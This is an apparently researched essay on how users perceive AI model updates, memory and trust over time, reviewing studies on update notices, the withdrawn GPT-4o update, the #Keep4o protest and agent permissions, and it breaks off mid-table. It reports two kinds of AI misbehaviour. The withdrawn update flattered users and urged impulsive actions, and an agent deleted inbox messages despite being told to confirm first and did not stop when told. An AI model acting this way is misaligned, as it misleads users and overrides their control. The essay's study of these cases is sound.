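These participants had used the system for only a few minutes. People who have talked to the same assistant for a year may well be quicker to notice a change in its manner, as ChatGPT's users were in 2025. They will find it harder to notice a change in how often it is right about shrimp paste, because they may see only one or two examples.

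### What people read into an update

A notice tells users that the system has changed, but they may take this to mean that it has improved. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) describes experiments in which people, with advice from an AI model, judged whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would fail to repay their loans. After 15 cases, participants learned that the model was updating and waited ten seconds, which made the update feel real. They then judged 15 more.

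Participants saw each piece of advice with an explanation, which listed the two features of the case that had contributed most to the advice. The researchers varied how much these explanations changed after the update, but everyone within each experiment received the same advice. Participants never found out whether the advice was right.

People know more about loans than about mushrooms, and this affected the results. In one loan experiment, with 394 people, the old model's explanations included details that most people consider irrelevant, such as the month of the loan. When the update replaced these with details like income and credit score, satisfaction rose by about 0.38 standard deviations compared with people whose explanations stayed the same. In a second experiment, 412 people saw the reverse change, and satisfaction fell by about the same amount. Stated trust moved in the same directions,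 though less clearly. With mushrooms, neither measure changed reliably.

The new explanations did not reliably change how often people followed the advice in any of the experiments. A questionnaire would have recorded a change in trust even though reliance did not change.

Wang and Yin also found that, among the participants who had best understood the old model, those who thought the explanations had changed more believed the new model to be more accurate, although they had no evidence about its accuracy. Wang and Yin suggest that people expect updates to be improvements, as advertisements for new products usually promise, and treat a bigger change as a bigger improvement. If so, a notice announcing a "major upgrade" could lead the woman with the allergy to check her recipes less carefully when she should check them more.

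Wang and Yin recommend highlighting the parts of an explanation that have changed and saying why they changed. Mohanty and colleagues suggest that notices describe effects on the user's own work instead of promising "better accuracy". For a cooking assistant, a useful notice might read "Oven times are more reliable. Check sauces and pastes for hidden allergens." To write it, the company would have to test for new mistakes and be willing to tell users about them.

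### Demonstrating the difference

A demonstration lets users judge an update for themselves, but their conclusion depends on which example they see. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested this in a gridworld, a simple game in which an agent moves around a board of squares. The agent earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for entering lava and 0.1 for every step.

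The researchers recruited 308 people and analysed the results of 280, after excluding those who gave no relevant feedback or failed an attention check. Each participant went through five rounds of feedback:

1. The participant watched the agent play on a board.
2. She reviewed its moves and entered the move she would have preferred wherever she disagreed.
3. The software compared several ready-trained agents and selected the one whose moves best matched all her corrections so far.
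4. It presented this agent to her as an update.
5. She accepted the update or kept the old version.

The groups differed in how the software presented the update. Sixty-nine people saw a short text notice that the agent had been updated, and the software adopted the new version automatically. The others watched the old and new versions play side by side. Of these, 62 saw them play on the board the participant had just corrected, 76 on a random board, and 73 on the board where the two versions' scores differed most.

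The researchers warned participants before each comparison that an update could make the agent worse. This could happen even though the updates came from the participants' own corrections. In the group that received only a notice, 74% of updates improved the score on the corrected board, but only 65% improved the average score across 18 test boards.

A choice counted as correct if the participant picked the version with the higher average score on those 18 boards. When an update was harmful, people who saw the board with the biggest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. People who saw the board they had corrected did so only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. The demonstration they saw was accurate, but it used a board where their corrections were most likely to have helped.

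Seeing the same board did help people judge that board. When an update was an improvement, 89.8% of their choices were correct for the corrected board, compared with 77.7% in the group that saw the biggest difference. An assistant could mislead the woman with the allergy in a similar way. If she complained about an oven time and the assistant showed her the same recipe with the time corrected, she would rightly conclude that it had fixed that recipe, but she would learn nothing about the curry.

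Participants' satisfaction with the demonstrations did not track how well they judged the updates. Average ratings did not differ significantly between the same board (4.98), the board with the biggest difference (4.90) and a random board (4.61). People did rate the same board higher (5.06 against 4.55) on one question, which asked whether the demonstration helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent. A company that chose demonstrations by user preference would have no reason to choose the one that exposed harmful updates.

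Better choices also led to better agents. Final agents scored 9.77 on average in the group that saw the biggest differences, compared with 9.02 in the random-board group and 8.11 in the group that received only notices. Participants then chose whether they or the agent would play a last round for a bonus. The group that had seen the biggest differences chose the agent most often, although its lead was statistically significant only over the random-board group. It was also the only group in which people who chose the agent had better agents than people who didn't, which suggests that they judged better when to rely on the agent.

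Choosing the most extreme example can hide an overall improvement. Suppose an update gains one point on each of 17 boards and loses ten on the eighteenth. It is better by about 0.4 points per board on average, but the demonstration would show only the loss. This bias towards bad news may be welcome to someone with an allergy, but it could make a good update look bad to someone choosing between two styles of email.

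The game also had a known scoring rule, so the software could calculate where two versions differed most. Most requests to an assistant have no such rule. A company could run some of a user's past requests through both models and show the pairs of answers that differ most, but two condolence letters can have no sentence in common and be equally good. This comparison would work better for requests with something definite to check, such as whether a recipe contains shellfish. Users would also have to agree to let the company reuse their old conversations. Solomon and colleagues have not tested the idea outside their game.

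### The update that OpenAI withdrew

ChatGPT's users had much less information in April 2025. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

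Someone who asked ChatGPT the same question every day that week could have received answers from the old model, the new model, and the new model with different instructions, all under the name GPT-4o.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses and making high-scoring ones more likely. It believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

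Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. As in the gridworld study, user satisfaction was a poor guide. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and decided to go ahead.

OpenAI also admitted that it had communicated badly. It did not announce the change proactively because it expected the change to be subtle, and it gave too little detail in its release notes about what was different. It promised to tell users about future updates, "subtle" or not, and to include known limitations in its announcements.

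Later notes do mention changes in manner. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI said users of GPT-5.2 Instant should notice answers that were "more measured and grounded in tone". This is better than no notice, but a user who has kept no old answers has little to compare the new ones with. She also has to know where to look, because OpenAI publishes its notes on models separately from its general list of product changes. In late October 2026, the newest entries in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* were about switching between accounts and higher usage limits.

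### When the old model disappears

The next big change was obvious to users. On 6 and 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many protested on social media under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #Keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for example as a friend or a source of comfort. About 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One person who used GPT-4o as a creative partner called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business".

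Another user, who had named ChatGPT Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." This user recognized Rui by the model's manner, so carrying every saved memory over to a new model would not have been enough.

Lai argues that the loss of choice turned individual complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. Posts that mentioned losing a choice used the language of rights, consent or agency more often than other posts (27.7% against 14.9%). Of the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% used that language. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal.

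This pattern fits Lai's argument but does not establish that losing the choice caused the protest. Lai measured both in the same posts, and they overlap in meaning, since someone who complains that a company forced a change on them is already close to complaining about consent. The result for the strongest wording also rests on only 16 posts.

The sample has other limits. The posts came from 381 accounts, averaging almost four each, so 27% is a share of posts, not people. Lai searched for a protest hashtag, which would have left out most users who preferred GPT-5 or did not care. People also write public posts for an audience and may exaggerate their feelings. The study is good evidence of why some people objected, but it cannot show how common their feelings were among ChatGPT's users.

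GPT-4o's return was temporary. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users 15 days' notice. It explained that it had restored GPT-4o because some paying users liked its warmth and needed more time to move their work to a new model. It said that it had since added controls for warmth and enthusiasm to its newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. However, 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in April 2025 would be 500,000 people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were again protesting, partly because they found the newer model cold.

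### What a choice of version can do

Keeping an old model available has practical uses as well as sentimental ones. Mohanty and colleagues ran a second study with ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying people in historical photographs. For two weeks, the users could switch between the old and new face-recognition models while investigating ten photographs each. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both together for 19. In one case, the old model ranked second a match that the new model did not return.

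These users could choose between the models but did not accurately understand how they differed. Some thought the new model was faster, although both took the same time. One guessed that it was reading words written on the photographs, and others disagreed about which model gave more weight to facial features. The website had told them only that a new model was available. A version menu would be more useful if it described what each model did better and worse.

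The woman with the allergy could switch gradually if she had access to both models. She could keep using the old one for curries while she learned where the new one makes mistakes, and send the same request to both whenever she was unsure.

Companies have reasons to limit access to older models. OpenAI says that retiring models lets it concentrate on the ones most people use. Companies should also withdraw some versions quickly, even if people like them, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. When the old model is safe, a transition period is a reasonable compromise. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, organizations on those plans can turn on selected older models for a limited time.

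When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it kept the model available through its API, the service that lets other software use its models. This gave developers more continuity than ordinary users, since anyone with the necessary skills could keep talking to GPT-4o, though without ChatGPT's memory and settings.

### Telling a memory change from a model change

A user who notices different behaviour may not know whether to correct a memory or get used to a new model. For example, someone who found ChatGPT unusually flattering at the end of April 2025 could reasonably have blamed either its memory or the model update. ChatGPT had recently begun to draw on people's past chats, and Jain and colleagues' experiments suggest that a memory profile can make a model more agreeable.

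An unpersonalised temporary chat helps to separate the two because it uses the current model without the user's memories or custom instructions. The comparison requires some preparation:

1. Choose a few requests with something definite to check. One could be a weak business plan with the question "Is this any good?" Another could be a request for a paella recipe, which should depend on the stored allergy.
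2. While the assistant is behaving normally, send each request ten times in ordinary chats and ten times in unpersonalised ones, starting a new chat each time.
3. Save the answers with the date and the name of the model, and keep a copy of the memory page and custom instructions.
4. When something seems different, repeat the requests in exactly the same words with the same model selected.

Suppose the user counts how many of the ten answers praise the weak business plan without criticizing it. The table shows invented results for two causes.

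| Type of chat | Before | After a memory change | After a model change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpersonalised | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Ordinary | 3 | 9 | 9 |

If a user's ordinary chats have changed but unpersonalised chats have not, the likely cause is something personal, such as a new memory or an edited instruction. If both have changed, the likely cause is the model or the company's instructions to it. If only the unpersonalised chats have changed, a stored preference, such as "be critical of my plans", may be hiding the model's new behaviour in ordinary use.

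Small differences are weak evidence that behaviour has changed. If a model praised the plan 70% of the time throughout, two sets of ten answers would differ by four or more about one time in twelve. A difference of six, as in the table, would arise by chance no more than about one time in 85.

The test can still point to the wrong cause. A new model may follow the same saved memory more strictly than the old one did, which would change the ordinary chats but not the unpersonalised ones. To check this, the user can compare the memory page with her saved copy. She can also paste the same set of old entries into an unpersonalised chat before each request. If the answers differ from those she got this way before, the model is probably treating the text differently, since the text itself hasn't changed.

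Testing can also change the behaviour it measures, because an assistant may learn from ordinary chats that the user keeps asking about paella. ChatGPT users can reduce this problem by running the ordinary half of the test in locked chats.

Testing five requests would take 100 chats each time. Few people would send that many by hand, but software could do it easily. An assistant could offer to save a handful of the user's requests as tests, run them with and without memory whenever the model changes, and show the user any answers that differ. These comparisons would also give the user the kind of demonstration that worked best in the gridworld, with examples from their own life.

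### What current interfaces leave out

Even a careful test cannot show which part of a model update changed the assistant's behaviour. The April 2025 update altered both the model and its use of memory. When OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday night, answers could have changed again in both ordinary and unpersonalised chats, even though the model was the same.

Users can learn little from a model's name about whether its behaviour has changed. By early May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year without renaming it. OpenAI also tests new versions on small groups of users before a wider release. Two people comparing answers from "the same" model may therefore be using different versions, and neither would learn this from a public announcement made after the trial.

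ChatGPT's list of sources covers only personal context, so it can stay the same when a change to the model or its instructions alters the assistant's behaviour. Background rewrites of the user's profile can be just as hard to notice.

Old conversations have a similar problem. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, chats that used a retired model continue with a newer one by default. If the woman with the allergy reopens a year-old conversation full of safe recipes and asks for one more, the new recipe comes from a model that wrote none of the others. A dated line marking where the new model takes over would warn her to check the ingredients. Each answer could also include a record of the versions of the model, instructions and memory that produced it, so that she could look them up when an answer surprised her.

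## How trust rises and falls over repeated use

A surprising answer can change how a user treats later ones. If a woman with a shellfish allergy finds shrimp paste in a supposedly safe recipe, she may read every ingredient list for months, even if the company fixes the problem within a week. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, used a betting game to measure how long this caution lasts.

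### Five confident mistakes

Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer from a simulated AI system and the system's confidence as a percentage. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned whether they had won. The questions had invented premises because some people had looked up the answers in an earlier version with real questions.

The confidence figures were normally a good guide. The system was right 70% of the time, and it showed 45% to 85% confidence when it was right and 20% to 55% when it was wrong. Someone who believed only the answers above 45% would judge about 91% of all answers correctly. The control group, which saw only normal questions, came close, judging 89% correctly and betting 7 cents on average.

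A second group saw ten normal questions, then five wrong answers with confidence figures of 70% or more, then 45 normal questions. They bet only 5 cents on average and judged 78% of answers correctly. In a follow-up, the researchers varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
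|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

A single confident error had no clear lasting effect on bets, but three did. After five or more, people's judgement improved again towards the end of the game, but their bets hardly changed. Those who had seen five errors were eventually correct 90% of the time but still bet only 5.3 cents. Wins and losses were equal in size, so anyone who was correct more than half the time would have done best on average by always betting the full 10 cents. Everyone in the game was too cautious by this standard, and the confident errors made them more cautious.

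Bets fell less in another group, which saw five right answers with confidence figures of only 10% to 40%. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that people may forgive underconfidence in a machine as they do in a person. Another reason is probably that people bet most when the figure is high, so a few high figures on wrong answers reduce their reliance on the answers they would otherwise have trusted most.

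The difference in earnings was much smaller. People earned 4.0 cents per question after the confident errors and 4.2 cents after the hesitant right answers, compared with 5.2 cents in the control group. But the game penalized both kinds of mistake equally, and in everyday life one is often worse than the other. The woman with the allergy would lose a minute reading the label if she doubted a correct answer about a curry paste, but she could have an allergic reaction if she believed a wrong one.

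Distrust also spread from one subject to the other. When the confident errors were all about mathematics or all about trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. Someone whose assistant makes a bad mistake about food may therefore start to doubt its help with emails, even if it has made no mistakes there.

The experiment differed from ordinary use of an assistant in several ways. The questions were invented, so participants could not draw on their own knowledge, and they learned immediately whether each answer was right. The game took less than seven minutes on average, and Dhuliawala and colleagues note that longer gaps between uses might soften people's reactions. A low bet is also an imperfect sign of distrust, because people were betting on their own judgement, so someone convinced that an answer was wrong could say so and bet 10 cents.

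### Five days of advice

In a Google DeepMind trial, Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people talk to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over several days about their relationships, on topics such as setting boundaries. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. The control version kept nothing between sessions, the memory version received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, and the survey version received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

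The table gives the results for five daily ratings as Cohen's *d*, a difference divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The standard deviation here measures the variation left within each person's ratings, which makes the values larger than they would be if it measured the variation between people.

| Rating | Change per session | Memory against control, first session | Survey against control, first session |
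|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.19 | −0.07 | +0.15 |
| Competence of the chatbot | +0.15 | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| Depth of the conversation | +0.12 | −0.12 | +0.01 |
| Willingness to act on the advice | +0.08 | −0.35 | −0.41 |
| Appropriateness of the chatbot's behaviour | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.08 |

Four of the five ratings rose with each session, as did usefulness ratings (+0.12). Closeness rose by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale between the first day and the fifth. Ratings of closeness, competence and usefulness rose no faster with the personalized versions than with the control. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure drove these changes more than personalization did.

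The control group is the most interesting for calibrated trust because people rated its chatbot as more and more competent, even though it learned nothing from one day to the next. They may have become better at using it or grown used to it. Each day also had a new topic, and if everyone discussed the topics in the same order, the later ones may have suited a chatbot better. The analysis leaves out the roughly one in ten people who dropped out after the first session, some of whom may have liked the chatbot less.

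The only significant differences between groups in the table were in willingness to act on the chatbot's advice. On the first day, people with either personalized version were less willing than the control group. The memory group can't have been reacting to being remembered, because there were no earlier conversations to remember. The researchers suggest that the cause was the instructions for personalizing answers, which only those two versions received. The survey group's willingness then rose by 0.05 more per session than the control group's.

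Memory seemed to affect how much people disclosed. A language model counted the feelings, opinions, experiences and facts about themselves that people mentioned. The count rose by 0.13 per session in every group, and by an extra 0.08 in the memory group. Over the five days, the memory group averaged 3.34 and the control group 3.04, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

Before and after the trial, participants also rated how comfortable they would be asking various advisers for help with personal matters. Personalization made no significant difference to their comfort with the chatbot. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking it than asking a friend (*d* = 0.62), an expert such as a therapist (0.66) or an acquaintance (1.26). The control and memory groups had become less comfortable asking people, while the survey group's comfort with friends and experts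 held steady. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire is more obviously a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a person. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how these ratings would have changed without one.

### Impossible uses for a paperclip

After the fifth session, participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip. They expected 10 cents for each physically possible use and a $2 bonus if every use they listed was possible. An assistant suggested 20 uses, ten of which the researchers had classed as impossible, such as slicing bread. Accepting the impossible ones counted as overreliance.

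Neither the memory group (*d* = 0.05) nor the survey group (*d* = 0.07) accepted significantly more impossible suggestions than the control group. The memory group accepted about 0.5 more possible suggestions than the control group (*d* = 0.17), which would be sensible reliance. The second result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating.

Some of the "impossible" uses are debatable. For example, a magnetized steel paperclip can replace a compass needle. Finding uses for a paperclip is also very different from getting advice on whether to confront a sister or leave a partner, the kind of advice people might have come to trust during the week. Participants did the task only once, so it cannot show whether their reliance grew along with their ratings of the chatbot's competence. The researchers planned the trial to detect effects of 0.3 or more, so they could have missed smaller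 effects of memory.

### Feeling known and judging competence

In the Google DeepMind trial, the memory and survey groups, whose chatbots had information about them, found the chatbot much more personal than the control group did (*d* = 0.67 and 0.79). They did not rate it as more competent.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found a similar separation in a single session with 407 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read about an invented city that was planning flood barriers, where experts recommended setting money aside for the risks. They decided whether to approve this budget, talked to an assistant that argued against the experts, and then decided again.

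The assistant gave every participant the same arguments. For one group, it explained them through each person's work, studies or hobbies. For a second, it was warm, with greetings, praise for the question and emojis. A third group got both features, and a fourth got neither. Participants noticed both features, but neither significantly changed how competent they found the assistant or how much they trusted it emotionally.

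Reliance did not change detectably either. Between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, whichever version they had talked to. Participants' confidence in the experts, rated out of 100, fell most with the plain, neutral assistant. Adding only warmth or only a personal angle made the drop about seven points smaller. An assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one.

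The personalization was heavy-handed, since the assistant announced that it would base its explanations on the user's background. The assistant also never agreed with the user. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier work in which personalization raised trust when an assistant shared people's opinions, so an assistant whose memory makes it sycophantic might have a different effect. There was no correct answer against which to judge the experts or the assistant, so the study shows that people deferred to the assistant but not whether doing so was a mistake.

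Feeling remembered may matter more for what people are willing to say. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026), 24 students talked to a voice assistant for about five minutes a day over ten sessions. The assistant searched its record of earlier conversations and opened each new conversation with something the student had mentioned before. Afterwards, the students rated their familiarity with the assistant, how comfortable they felt disclosing things, how well it remembered and understood them, the quality of the conversation and their enjoyment.

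Students' comfort in disclosing things was the only measure that rose reliably, by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale from the first session to the last. Ratings of the assistant's memory stayed flat, even though it had more to remember each day. Students who felt better remembered in one session were more comfortable disclosing things in the next. Enjoyment also seemed to influence how well remembered they felt, since enjoying one session predicted feeling better remembered in the next. Users' impressions of how well an assistant remembers them may therefore not reflect what it has stored.

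One student said that after the assistant forgot her cat's name and repeated its questions, she stopped trying to build a relationship with it and used it for speaking practice instead. This may have been a healthy adjustment, but it was a large one for a single lapse. The study had no comparison group using an assistant without memory and did not measure competence or reliance, so it cannot show whether feeling remembered leads people to accept more of an assistant's advice.

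### Showing uncertainty day after day

An interface could try to keep trust in line with reliability by showing how uncertain each answer is. *Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 51 drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash, whose income was at stake. The drivers were to use a tool for seven days that recommended working hours and estimated what they would earn.

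The tool showed drivers its estimates in one of four ways: a single figure for the week, a figure for each day, a range from a bad week to a good one, or the same range with hedged wording. The hedged version described what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average, instead of what "you" would earn.

| Display | Trust before use (1 to 5) | Trust during use | Reliance during use | Trust after use |
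|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly figure | 3.34 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 3.59 |
| Daily figures | 3.63 | 3.08 | 0.60 | 3.27 |
| Range | 4.18 | 3.52 | 0.50 | 3.52 |
| Range with hedged wording | 3.37 | 2.77 | 0.59 | 3.21 |

The figures in the last three columns come from statistical models that adjust for how well the estimates matched the drivers' earnings, so they are useful for comparing displays but are not plain averages.

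Drivers who saw a range trusted the tool significantly more before using it than those who saw a single figure. This difference shrank during the week and was gone by the end. A company that tested the display only on the first day would have concluded that ranges build trust.

Daily figures and hedged ranges were associated with the lowest trust during the week but with significantly more reliance than the weekly figure. Chen and colleagues suggest that these displays gave drivers more realistic expectations, which kept them interested even though they trusted the tool less. Dropout may explain part of this pattern. Only 33 of the 51 drivers finished, and the researchers counted drivers as relying on the tool if they maintained or increased their use of it, and as not relying on it if they dropped out. If sceptical drivers left the other two groups, trust there would look higher because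 they were no longer answering.

These results are tentative because each display had about 13 drivers. The interviews also suggest that people read the same display differently. One driver lost trust because the low end of his range seemed impossibly low, while others used the high end as a target.

*Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing a model's confidence helped people rely on the model when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong. A chart of the model's past performance did not clearly help, and may have encouraged people to accept wrong advice. A line such as "95% of recipes correct so far" could similarly reassure the woman with the allergy about the one recipe she ought to check. Showing confidence has a weakness too, since a handful of badly wrong figures in the betting game was enough to put people off the accurate ones that followed.

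### Repairing trust after a failure

In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) used two experimental tasks to compare strategies for regaining lost trust, such as apologies, denials and promises. They were interested in cases where the AI has expertise that the person lacks. People in these cases have trouble recognizing the AI's mistakes, and for the same reason they may not notice when it improves.

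According to Solomon and colleagues, Pareek and colleagues found that telling users the model has been updated can help to repair trust after a failure, even if the notice gives no details. This is useful if the update fixed the problem, but otherwise the notice would restore trust that the assistant had not earned, and users would be no better able to tell whether it had improved.

Most other evidence on repeated failures comes from robots. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews this work and names explanations, apologies and promises of improvement as the most effective responses, with explanations working better alongside an apology. However, *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which all three lost their power to restore trust as failures accumulated. Trust fell more sharply after a broken promise than after simpler kinds of repair. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes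 a study in which no strategy fully restored trust, but notes that the robot kept failing, which may have left too little time for trust to recover.

People should lose trust in a robot that keeps failing, so some of these results reflect good judgement. The results still suggest that an assistant should be careful with promises like "I'll remember that next time". The tests of memory systems showed that assistants often fail to carry out corrections, and if an assistant has promised to remember one, failing to carry it out also breaks that promise.

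*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that people broadly preferred chatbot apologies that explained the mistake. They disagreed about what kind of apology suited hallucinations, in which a model presents invented information as fact. Each scripted exchange covered one mistake and one apology, so the study can't show how people would feel about repeated apologies from the same assistant.

### Warnings that adapt to the user

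An assistant could also adjust its warnings to a user's current trust in it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) hypothesizes that people who start a problem with high trust will accept more wrong advice on it, and that people who start with low trust will reject more right advice. If so, it would be most useful to prompt users to check the answer when their trust is high and to show them supporting evidence when it is low.

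The software would first have to estimate how much the user trusts it. Asking after every answer would be tiresome, but past behaviour provides some evidence. Dhuliawala and colleagues tried to predict how much participants would bet. A program that used only the current confidence figure was off by 2.9 cents on average, hardly better than always guessing the same amount (3.2 cents). Adding the person's history reduced the error to between 1.8 and 2.1 cents, depending on the method. The best single predictor was how much the person had bet before.

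Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that a system could use such predictions to raise trust when it is low. A company would have an obvious commercial interest in doing this, but higher trust helps the user only if the next answer is right, which the software usually can't determine.

Warnings may also stop working. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) discusses cognitive forcing, which makes people think for themselves, for example by having them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Such methods have reduced overreliance, mostly among people who enjoy effortful thinking. But researchers have mainly tested them in single sessions, and de Jong expects people who see the same prompt repeatedly to learn to click through it, as they do with security warnings. An adaptive warning would appear less often, which might slow this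 down. A fair test would need to run for weeks and measure whether people still caught errors at the end.

### What people say and what they do

The studies with new experimental results differ in whether they asked people about trust or recorded their behaviour.

| Study | What people reported | What people did | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting game | Nothing about trust | Judged answers and placed bets | At every question |
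| Google DeepMind trial | Closeness, competence, usefulness, willingness to act on advice | Disclosed personal details, accepted suggestions | Daily, except for suggestions (once) |
| Flood barriers | Emotional trust and trust in competence | Kept or changed a decision | Trust once, decision before and after |
| Voice assistant | Familiarity, feeling remembered, comfort, quality, enjoyment | Nothing about reliance | After each session |
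| Gig drivers | Trust in the tool | Continued, reduced or stopped using it | Daily |

Studies that measured both trust and reliance often found that they diverged. Among the gig drivers, a one-point difference in trust was associated with a difference of only 3 percentage points in the share who kept relying on the tool, which was not statistically significant. Drivers whose earnings had met the tool's estimate were 21 percentage points more likely to keep relying on it than equally trusting drivers whose earnings had fallen short. For this tool, drivers' recent results predicted their next decision better than their questionnaire answers did.

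In the flood-barrier experiment, people who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow its advice. Yazan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that these people may have overrated their ability to judge the advice, or may have used it strategically without thinking highly of the assistant. People who rated the assistant as more competent were also more likely to follow it, while emotional trust made no significant difference. Because participants answered the trust questions after deciding, some may have adjusted their opinion of the assistant to fit their decision.

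The same kind of gap between behavior and self-report appeared in what people disclosed. In the Google DeepMind trial, people in the memory group mentioned more about themselves as the days went on, but they described their conversations as no more intimate than the control group did, so a survey about privacy would have missed the change.

Asking people how often they think the system is right can bring the two kinds of evidence closer together. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) uses these estimates as an indirect measure of trust. Researchers can compare an estimate of 80% with the system's actual accuracy to see whether it is too high, which they can't do with a trust rating from 1 to 5.

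### When accuracy itself changes

None of these studies followed people through a lasting change in an assistant's accuracy. In the betting game, the system was unreliable for a few questions and then returned to normal. The drivers' tool used the same estimation method all week, and nobody measured whether the relationship advice got better or worse.

The box game and the gridworld experiment came closer to studying assistants that learn over time, because both changed the system while people were using it. Solomon and colleagues also cite research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse.

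De Jong summarizes several studies in which a team led by Patricia Kahr examined repeated use. When people made a series of legal decisions with an AI, their trust depended on its accuracy, the kind of explanation it gave and when its errors occurred. In a field study, logistics professionals came to trust a planning system over time although they knew it was imperfect. They valued transparency and consistency as well as performance, so they could still lose trust in a system after an update that improved it but made it less predictable.

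Measuring reliance as an assistant's accuracy changes is harder than measuring it once. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reports that researchers still have no agreed method for judging whether reliance is appropriate over repeated interactions. A person who accepts fewer answers this month may have noticed a decline in accuracy, be reacting to one memorable mistake, or be asking harder questions. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know which answers were right, but nobody checks the answers to much of what people ask an assistant at home.

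## Approvals, activity logs and growing delegation

A user can ignore a bad answer, but an assistant that acts for her may spend her money before she notices a mistake. Suppose the woman with the shellfish allergy lets her assistant order her groceries. The food will go to her old flat if the assistant still has her Leeds address on file, and the order may include prawns if a faulty merge has changed her allergy entry to "can eat shellfish".

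*Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional interpretation becomes stored information, a plan or an executable request. After that point, the agent has to check that the result matches what the user wanted, repair any mismatch and tell them what happened. A shop's confirmation of a grocery order is better evidence than the agent's statement that it placed the order.

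Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify almost a million tool calls, which are single actions such as running code or sending a message. About 0.8% of them, such as emailing a customer, appeared irreversible. But agents make many calls, and at that rate a job with 100 of them would include nearly one irreversible action on average.

Telling an agent in the chat to ask for approval may not be enough to make it do so. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A dependable approval rule has to be part of the software that carries out the action, so that the action cannot run until the user agrees.

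### From asking every time to a standing permission

In the first few weeks, the assistant might fill a basket every Thursday and ask before paying. After the woman has approved four orders in a row, it could suggest a standing permission, which would let it place similar orders without asking.

The assistant cannot tell from her four approvals how far that permission should extend, just as it could not tell from three shortened emails how long a condolence letter should be. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permissions they give agents. They warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because people may approve out of fatigue. The assistant should therefore propose a rule that she can edit, and keep it visible afterwards.

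| Part | Example | Where she should see it |
|---|---|---|
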